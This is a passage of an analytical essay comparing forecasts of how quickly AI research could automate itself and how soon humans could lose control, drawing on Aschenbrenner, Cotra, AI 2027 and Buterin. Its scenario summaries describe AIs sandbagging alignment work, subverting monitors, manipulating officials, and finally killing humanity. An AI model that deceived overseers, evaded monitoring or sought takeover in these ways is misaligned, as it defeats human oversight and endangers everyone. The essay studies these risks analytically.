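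Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury put the objection another way. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they have too few chips. Aschenbrenner answered that only a few thousand of them are comparable to staff at the AI labs, that most worked on other problems, and that they lack the labs' accumulated know-how. These are fair points, but they also make the comparison weak evidence about what happens when skilled, well-informed researchers are plentiful and chips are scarce.

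Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a stronger version of this objection. Every copy uses chips that could have run experiments, so the article argues that a company should run no copies at all if their ideas are only as good as the best human researcher's. If a laboratory gives half its experimental chips to copies, the remaining experiments must be twice as productive just to break even, and twenty times as productive to reach a multiplier of 10. That conclusion goes too far, since even human-level copies could save more computing power than they use by catching bugs before an expensive run. But the argument does make the quality of the copies matter more than their number, which weakens the claim that a great many human-level researchers would be enough.

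Another objection is that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate, and until AI can do it, the rest has to wait for humans. Aschenbrenner thought this would add a couple of years, and gave a slower schedule. In 2026 or 2027, AI engineers with blind spots would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later, AI would do more than 90% of the research, and progress would be at least three times faster. Tenfold acceleration and superintelligence would follow in 2028 or 2029.

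The first stage of that schedule has more or less happened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI's public plan is to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" and, a little over a year later, a fully automated research workforce.

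Aschenbrenner used a rough calculation to answer another objection, that progress might fizzle out because ideas get harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement lets a company run a hundred times as many AI researchers, and the next hundredfold takes only ten times as many, each improvement supplies more than enough researchers for the next. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has also grown, by about fivefold a year since 2020, or more than 600-fold in four years. If experiments drove the improvement more than staff did, progress by AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would probably slow down. Later models of the research feedback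 loop are designed to separate the effects of staff and experiments.

### The copy count with figures from 2025 and 2026

Both of Karnofsky's inputs have turned out too high for current AI. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-thousandth of his figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and that human thought runs at about 30,000 tokens an hour, or eight a second. A copy that thinks at human speed therefore needs roughly 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, at most a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumed. Dividing Grok 4's training compute by this rate gives about 3 to 19 million copy-years instead of 300 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines two companies' models.

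Aschenbrenner's method, which goes through money, is easier to update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is $5.7 million an hour. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, it buys 570 billion tokens an hour. The number of copies then depends on how many tokens equal an hour of human work:

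| Tokens per hour of human work | Where the figure comes from | Copies on the whole budget | Copies on half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Aschenbrenner's guess at human thought | 95 million | 48 million |
| 30,000 | Epoch AI's figure for human thought | 19 million | 9.5 million |
| 100,000 | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, low end | 5.7 million | 2.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, high end | 570,000 | 290,000 |

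At about $2 per chip-hour, the figure in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the $50 billion budget would keep some 2.9 million chips running all year. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and had been quadrupling its computing power every year.

The conversion from tokens to human work is much less certain, and it alone can change the answer by a factor of more than 150. The bottom two rows deserve the most weight because they are based on tasks GPT-5 completed rather than on the speed of a person's inner monologue. With half the budget reserved for experiments, they imply roughly 300,000 to 3 million copies working around the clock. The number could be higher, since the price of a token covers more than the cost of the chips. It could be lower if a human-level researcher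 has to think for longer than GPT-5 does on a software task.

Epoch AI estimated that AI in 2025 could supply the equivalent of 7 million digital workers on eight-hour days, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch stresses that these workers could do only the tasks AI could already do. Tom Davidson had expected a similar number. In an interview quoted in *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, he predicted that 3 million copies of GPT-5 would run in parallel, and 30 million of GPT-6. Estimates for all the world's chips are larger. A report of October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, one leading company runs fewer but faster copies,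 about a million at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing power.

Reducing the number of copies lengthens the interval less than proportionally. Aschenbrenner paired a millionfold increase in effort with a tenfold increase in the speed of progress. If speed rises as a fixed power of effort, an assumption made here only for illustration, that power is one sixth. Replacing his 100 million copies with 300,000 to 3 million then lowers the multiplier from 10 to between about 4 and 5.5, and a decade of progress takes two to three years instead of one. That range of multipliers is close to MacAskill's estimate of three to five years' progress in one year. Overestimating the number of copies by a factor of a hundred would therefore matter less to Aschenbrenner's forecast than being wrong about how much the extra effort achieves.

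### Where the copies run and who would notice

In all three accounts, the copies first run under human direction, on machines owned or used by the company that trained them. The accounts differ in how that direction fails.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies spread through the economy and then acquire machines of their own. He also considered a world that keeps human-level AI to a small share of its chips, but he thought it no safer, because a single escaped copy could rent the idle machines and multiply. He described this situation with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere". Idle machines have since become scarcer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but other customers were using the rest, and the price of an hour on an AI chip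 had risen by about 30% by May 2026. An escaped AI would have to outbid paying users or hide among them, which would slow it down and might attract attention.

Cotra's copies stay in Magma's data centre and have no need to escape, because Magma's instructions and rewards gradually lose their influence over them. Aschenbrenner's copies also start inside the company that developed them, and he expected their superintelligent successors to be running the military and the economy some years after the intelligence explosion. In both accounts, the point of no return could pass while every copy was still on the machine where its owner had put it. By then, switching off the machines would mean giving up whatever depended on them.

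All three expected people to see some warning signs. Karnofsky thought there would be scattered incidents, but he compared the final takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting as soon as they see that they could win. Cotra feared that the evidence would stay ambiguous for years, because a model that has become safe looks the same as one that has learned to pass safety tests. In another chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner imagined staff who catch an AI misbehaving in a test, adjust its training until the problem disappears, and carry on without understanding why. He expected early systems to probably reason in English, which people can read, but systems at the end of the intelligence explosion almost certainly not to. On his schedule, people would lose that safeguard less than a year after AI research is fully automated.

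### A country's lead and humanity's loss of control

Some of the shortest figures in *Situational Awareness* measure how far ahead one country must be to dominate another. Humans are still in charge on the winning side, so these figures are not estimates of the time to human disempowerment. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he wrote, a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

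Aschenbrenner discussed the loss of human control to AI separately and in less definite terms. *Superalignment* says that AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in under a year, that militaries adopt it within a few years, and that the AI systems might at some point conspire to cut humans out, "whether suddenly or gradually". He gave no date for this and did not consider it the most likely outcome. He called alignment solvable and said that misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest risk from AI.

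Readers can infer a date for the point of no return only by combining the two chapters. If the first superintelligences could defeat a rival's armed forces before they are widely deployed, misaligned ones might be able to defeat their owners, and the point of no return could come roughly a year after AI research is automated. If they must first be built into armies and factories, it would come a few years later. Aschenbrenner did not make this inference, and it assumes that an AI acting against its developer could use its abilities as freely as one following its developer's orders.

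The lead between countries still affects the interval, because it determines how long the leading country can delay without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner thought that safety might require a pause of, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could pause that long and keep its lead, but he expected a country only two months ahead to race on, since pausing would put it behind.

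## AI 2027: nine months to the loss of control, three years to extinction

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's staff find signs that their most capable AI is working against them. In the "race" ending, which the authors wrote first because it seemed most plausible to them, the company carries on. Humans lose control three months later, and almost all of them are dead two and a half years after that. In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down and the outcome is better.

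OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to help develop the next. The authors date nearly every event, so the intervals are easy to measure:

| Date | Event in the race ending | Months since the superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 0 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 5 |
| October 2027 | A committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | 7 |
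| November 2027 | Agent-5 is a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | 8 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, and the last month of plausible human control | 9 |
| 2028 | AI systems direct a fast-growing robot economy | 10 to 21 |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to merge their AIs | 22 to 33 |
| Mid-2030 | Extinction | about 39 |

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. That is nine months after the superhuman coder, and extinction comes about 39 months after the coder. Both intervals are shorter if the starting point is later. They are five and 35 months from July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI, and four and 34 months from the superhuman AI researcher, which is METR's starting point. From superintelligence, there is almost no time before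 the loss of control and 30 months before extinction.

These dates are accurate to a month at best. A table in the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* puts the superhuman AI researcher in August, but in the story it first appears in September.

### Human research time divided by a multiplier

The intervals between the 2027 milestones draw on the *Takeoff Forecast*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland released with the scenario. For each step, as with the one from coder to researcher described earlier, they took the time humans alone would need with the same staff and chips and divided it by a rising progress multiplier.

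The step from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one shows how the method works and how much judgement goes into it. The authors supposed that by the time AI matches a typical OpenBrain researcher, the field will have done about ten years of research at its 2025 pace. They guessed that humans alone would need five more years to build an AI as good as the company's best researcher, so the total grows from 10 years to 15, or 1.5-fold. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far again above the best human. If each equal gain in skill requires the total to grow by the same factor, it must grow 1.5-fold twice more:

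15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years in total, and 34 − 15 = 19 more years

Humans alone would therefore need about 19 years. The multiplier is 25 at the start of the step and 250 at the end. At 25 the whole step would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of research, the answer is:

(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years

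This is a little under four months, and it matches the median in the authors' simulation. Their figures for all three steps are:

| Step | Humans alone | Multiplier | Median time with AI | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 3 months |
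| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 1 month |

On these figures, AI systems do 118 years of human research in about nine months, and 95 of those years in the last two months. The date therefore depends most on the early part of the forecast. An error of ten human years would change the date by about a year in the first step, but by only about a week in the last.

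The three medians add up to nine months, as in the scenario, but the simulation gives a median of thirteen months for all three steps together, because each step has some chance of taking extremely long. For the last step, the authors' 80% range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They fixed the story's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast, and they considered the two sets of dates nearly equally plausible.

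Small changes in the guesses have large effects. If humans would need ten years instead of five to get from a typical AI researcher to the best, the 19 years in the worked example become 60, and the step takes eleven months instead of four. A few professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, consulted for the forecast, also expected slower progress. Their combined median was just over half a year for the first step and a year for the second, compared with 0.3 years each in the simulation. However, the simulation leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which would shorten every step.

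The AI Futures Project warns that AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. Scaling the nine months by that factor gives a range from under two months to almost four years.

### Why chips limit the multiplier

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for their experiments. The progress multiplier is 10, which AI 2027 describes as about a year of algorithmic progress every month. AI as a whole improves only about five times faster than usual, because half of its normal progress comes from added computing power, and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before.

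The multiplier reaches 25 in August and 50 in September. By then OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is a better AI researcher than any human and thinks about 50 times faster. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up research only fiftyfold because they have far more ideas than chips to test them on.

Aschenbrenner assigned a multiplier of just 10 to the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers. *AI 2027* assigns a multiplier of 50 to about a seventh as much labour. Much of the difference comes from its assumption that better researchers choose better experiments, and so learn more from the same chips.

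Kokotajlo and Lifland based their multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher largely on informal polls. They first imagined that OpenBrain's human staff worked 30 times faster, with a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. They had polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on computing. Extending the trend to a thirtieth gave them 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.) They guessed that having 30 times as many workers would triple the result, and that making every worker as good as the company's best would multiply it by another 2.5. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which they thought might halve the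 total, and this left them with 26.

Another estimate, from a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, was 24. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about their colleagues. A third method, which multiplied a list of separate improvements, gave 417, but the authors set it aside because it felt too high to them. Halving all the multipliers would double the length of every step, so loss of control would take eighteen months instead of nine.

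The multiplier also compares AI's progress with the progress humans would make from the same starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that progress will continue. If human researchers would exhaust a line of improvement in five to ten years, an AI workforce with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in about three to five weeks. In the scenario, Agent-4 soon approaches the limits of its design, and Agent-5, which has a new design, replaces it.

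### The vote to continue

In the scenario, tests in September suggest that Agent-4 has been deliberately underperforming on some alignment research, and tools that read its internal activity indicate that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable.

In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House creates a committee of officials and company executives to oversee the project. Its members hear that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, and they vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. In November China's leader, who has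 also heard an argument that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions for a joint pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning.

People therefore have three months between the first serious evidence and the last month in which they could plausibly keep control. They use none of that time to delay the AI, so the third term in the sum is zero. If two committee members had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have slowed down.

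OpenBrain could pause for roughly two months without falling behind DeepCent, and perhaps somewhat longer, since DeepCent has only half as much computing power. OpenBrain's lead had been about six months in mid-2026, but it shrank after Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February 2027. If the theft had failed, the committee might have had time to investigate without giving up first place.

In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the authors now think it more likely that several companies will be in a close race. Each would then have even less room to pause, although the public would probably learn sooner what the best AIs could do, because each company would have less time to keep a model to itself.

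AI 2027 also shortens the time after the vote by assuming that Agent-4 can make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's interests within about a month, although OpenBrain's researchers never managed to align Agent-4. At 60 times human speed, each of Agent-4's 300,000 copies does five years of thinking in that month. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked whether alignment would also be hard for an AI. Lifland agreed that alignment's difficulty for humans and for AIs is probably correlated, but estimated that Agent-4 puts in at least a thousand times as much effort as humans would. Lifland also thought that an AI might find it easier to pass on its existing goals than people find it to instil different ones. If Agent-4 could not align Agent-5, it would have to hold back its replacement or try to escape, and either could take longer or expose it.

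Agent-4 otherwise has little reason to escape, unlike Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. A few companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped copy would probably fall behind the AIs that stayed, and people who noticed it might unite against it. By staying, Agent-4 and then Agent-5 gain influence over OpenBrain's decisions and later over the government's. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. Losing control this way requires no robots, so construction adds no time to the nine months.

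The December date for the loss of control is less certain. AI 2027 says that humans could probably still shut Agent-5 down if it attempted an open coup that month. But by then there is no realistic prospect that they will decide to shut it down, because the officials who would have to give the order rely on Agent-5 and see no reason to distrust it. A stricter reader might put the point of no return in mid-2028, when Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy and has fully subverted the system that monitors it, which would make the interval about fifteen months.

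### Thirty months of waiting

After December 2027, an AI already far more capable than humans behaves well for about two and a half years before it kills them. Life improves for most people during this period. Agent-5 manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced, new medicines arrive every week, and politicians become generous with the proceeds. People mock AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted have not happened.

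Agent-5 waits mainly because it prioritises certainty over speed. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that if it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach, but it might lose everything in a failed coup. At the end of 2027, humans still have nuclear weapons and a large lead in physical power, and they could shut it down.

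That danger fades as the robot economy grows. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. At first, human workers build the factories by following the AI's detailed instructions. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month and using most of their new capacity to build more. AI 2027 assumes that the zones would double their output in about a year on their own, and faster while they can trade with the human economy.

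The two AIs have different goals, and a war between them would be risky for both. So in 2029 they negotiate what looks like a peace treaty between the two countries, under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them. It is supposed to serve all of humanity, but it serves a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it. After that, no rival AI is left that might side with people.

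In 2029 everybody knows that the AI could overpower humanity. Consensus-1 keeps waiting because more power makes its success more certain and because it must be able to do without human labour, no longer because it fears being shut down. Early in 2030 the robot economy runs out of room in its zones and begins to spread into places where people live. About three months later Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The date of extinction depends on how fast the factories fill the available land. If the factories grew half as fast, people might live years longer but would lose control at the same time.

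Filan asked why the takeover takes so long when the AI is so capable. "I don't think we feel strongly about the exact number," Lifland replied, adding that they had not thought much about the exact timing. In his account, the AI sees only a very small risk that people will take back control, and it wants to be extremely sure it can survive without them. He admitted that this combination may be slightly odd, since the AI is confident in its hold over people but not yet in its own industry. The AI also faces some risk from waiting, such as a solar flare or another natural disaster.

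The 30 months are therefore much less certain than the nine. They aren't based on a forecast of how long the AI would wait, and an AI that was more worried about being found out, or about a rival, might attack much earlier with less preparation. It might also never attack. Lifland told AXRP that he put the probability of a misaligned AI killing all humans under 50%, and that many of the authors put it near 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take few of such an AI's resources, and it might care about them slightly. In that case people would still lose control in December 2027, but extinction would never follow.

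### Buterin's objection: defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario is one-sided because the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a civilisation that can do this should be able to protect itself against a pandemic.

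Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, within Buterin's range of ten to twenty. He thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so his claim holds only towards the top of the range. A superintelligence could also create new diseases. Buterin adds that constant genetic monitoring of the environment would make it hard for any new disease to spread worldwide unnoticed.

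These defences could matter even if they are imperfect. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. This fits AI 2027, in which Consensus-1 waits because it wants to be certain of success. If Consensus-1 is that cautious, better defences should make it wait longer, or decide that living alongside people is safer than trying to kill them.

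Buterin's defences would do less to prevent the loss of control. He names three preconditions for them: the leading AI must not control local security forces, must not be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and must not have persuaded the public that defence is unnecessary. In the scenario, the first and third have failed by 2030 because Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media. Buterin also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. But in the scenario, the second-strongest AI is also misaligned and has made a deal with the strongest. For his defences to work, people would need a capable AI on their side before 2029.

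On hacking, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He acknowledges that most experts are less optimistic. He argues that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good point about what is technically possible, but it assumes that the AIs doing the work want the code to be secure, and in the scenario OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its own cybersecurity.

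Of Buterin's proposals, his defence against persuasion bears most directly on the first nine months. He would give people loyal AI advisers that run on their own devices, so that they face a superhuman persuader with a slightly weaker AI on their side. It might be enough to supply the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the key decisions, which is more realistic in a short time than supplying everyone. Such advisers might have helped officials resist Agent-5 in November and December. They would not necessarily have changed the committee's October vote to go on, since a weaker AI, Agent-3, had already helped to expose Agent-4, and the committee knew about the evidence.

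Kokotajlo replied in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, but that misalignment in weaker ones may be tolerable. This reverses the priorities of Buterin, who wants to spread AI widely enough that no single system can dominate. He fears that building one dominant AI would remove the means of resisting it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on the defences people could start building now and another on the point where events would diverge. That is a fair request, because Buterin's objection is hard to assess without dates, and filters that became common in 2032 would be too late to help anyone in 2030.

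Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures may be unrealistic on a short schedule, but he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative scenario, Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline would allow more defensive technology.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have since moved in that direction. Its December 2025 model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. Defenders would gain most of that time before the interval begins, but they might also gain some within it, because Lifland expects a later start to go with a slower takeoff. If automating coding takes more computing power and better algorithms than expected, getting from there to superintelligence probably will too.

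## Models of how fast automated research speeds itself up

Most of the short intervals depend on a loop in which AI improves AI software, and the better software does the next round of research faster. The loop may not speed up, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Since 2023, forecasters have built several models to estimate which effect is stronger. The models give different answers, and until November 2026 there was very little data to check them against.

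### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them. It measures AI by effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all the tasks than to perform 20% of them. The model then calculates how quickly AI crosses that gap as it takes over a growing share of the research into software and chips.

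As an invented example, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap would take four years. If automation doubles the pace at the halfway point, to a hundredfold a year, the second half takes one year instead of two, and the total falls to three. Davidson's central estimate was also about three years.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. When the AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025, it reviewed earlier ones and found that chips and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast therefore moved about a decade earlier, although the model's feedback loop stayed the same. Faster growth also shortens the interval because AI crosses the gap sooner, but the interval was only about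 three years, so it can shrink by much less than the forecast date moved.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Davidson did not claim that the 2023 model worked well for the period after AI has automated all AI research. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addressed this period in papers on the software intelligence explosion. They considered a case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so only better software can speed up research. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done doubles.

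Suppose r is 2. One doubling of total research then yields two doublings of software, so a single doubling of software requires the total to grow by the square root of 2, or 1.41-fold. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips do twice as much research a month, and the doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long as the last one. For any r:

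time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.8 months | 3 years |
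| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 8 years | over 500 years |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, about 20 months from the start if r is 2. Real software would approach some limit before then, and r would fall. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. When r is close to 1, which side of the threshold it falls on matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. Ten doublings, which make software a thousand times more efficient, take three years at an r of 1.2 and twelve years at 0.8.

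In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI first automates the research, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more chips, although in their scenario all the progress has to come from software.

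Davidson and Houlden's value of r comes mainly from the decline in the computation AI needs to reach a given performance. Companies were also buying more chips for experiments over the same period, so this trend may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply. Davidson and Houlden used their judgement to correct for this kind of problem. The evidence does not settle whether progress would accelerate, because their central value is so close to 1 and their range is so wide.

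### Coding, research taste and chips

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 divides AI research into two skills. Coding covers everything involved in carrying out experiments, and research taste covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

The model has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. The original version estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human) that AI can complete with a given reliability. It then adjusts for growth in chips and staff and for the help AI already gives. The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. This stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when the stage begins, and if that taste improves quickly. In the third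 stage, AI has made human researchers obsolete and improves itself, passing superintelligence as it approaches whatever limits intelligence has.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that a very fast intelligence explosion would have to come mostly from better research taste. In the model, unlimited coding labour with today's taste makes research only about 15 times faster, because the supply of chips still limits experiments. A researcher with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same experiments.

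Whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating depends on two numbers, M and beta. M is how many factors of ten better taste adds to research effort when software becomes ten times more efficient. Beta is how many factors of ten accumulated research must grow by for the next tenfold gain in efficiency. Progress accelerates if M is greater than beta, so the ratio of M to beta plays the same role as r.

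The group estimates beta from the history of the field. It bases M on surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other domains. Lifland said that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves, although a fast explosion depends on it more than anything else.

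The forecast behind AI 2027 assumed that chips stayed fixed and that each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last (close to the r = 2 row in the table). With the new model's median settings, taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last (as in the r = 0.8 row). Each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the speedup is at least as sharp as in the older forecast. But in the new model the company can also keep buying chips, so AI keeps improving even where doublings slow down. The new model therefore gives lower odds than the older forecast to both very slow and very fast takeoffs.

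Small revisions can move the estimate across the threshold between fading and accelerating progress. In August 2026, after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised the estimated advantage of the best researcher over the median one from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and also raised by about a tenth the estimated speed at which AI's taste improves, the AI Futures Project reported. If Lifland's other settings stay the same, these changes raise M divided by beta from roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast taste improves is 30% higher than Lifland's new one, and using it would raise the ratio to about 1.2. Lifland and Kokotajlo work on the same model, but their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they differ on one number that hardly anybody has measured.

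### Lifland's two years, and why subtracting dates misleads

In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the same interval and an 80th percentile of about ten years, or perhaps a bit more.

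At that time Lifland's median dates were 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI, and 2036 for superintelligence. Lifland's median estimates of the intervals were shorter than the gaps between those dates. The median time from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI was about 1.25 years, compared with a three-year gap between the median dates, and the median time from the automated coder to superintelligence was two years, compared with a four-year gap.

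The figures are consistent because both waits have long tails. Suppose the wait for automated coding is equally likely to be one, two or six years, and so is the further wait for top-expert AI, regardless of how long the first took. Each wait has a median of two years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. Subtracting the median dates would give a gap of five years, but the median gap is two. Intervals calculated from published median dates will therefore usually be too long.

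### How far extra labour goes without extra chips

All these models have to assume how well labour can make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Model treats the two as slight complements, so with a fixed number of chips even unlimited labour brings limited progress. A simpler model that METR published in February 2026 uses the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, in which more labour always raises output and no ceiling exists. The table compares the formulas with chips held fixed. It gives labour and chips equal weight, an assumption made only for this example:

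| Labour grows by a factor of | Research output, Cobb–Douglas | Research output, slight complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 6.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 46 times |

At ten times the labour, which is close to what some people at Anthropic report today, the formulas give results too close for any realistic measurement to distinguish. At a million times, the results differ by a factor of more than 20. Current data are therefore weak evidence about the part of the loop that would produce an interval of weeks or months. METR argues in its note that the choice of formula hardly matters for its purpose, since the ratio of labour to chips changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period it covers, but adds that the fastest trajectories are the most sensitive to that ratio.

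Training time also limits the speed-up, because a better training method helps only once a company has trained a new AI with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. When r is 2, software is doubling every six weeks by the fifth doubling, a pace it could not keep up if a training run took two months.

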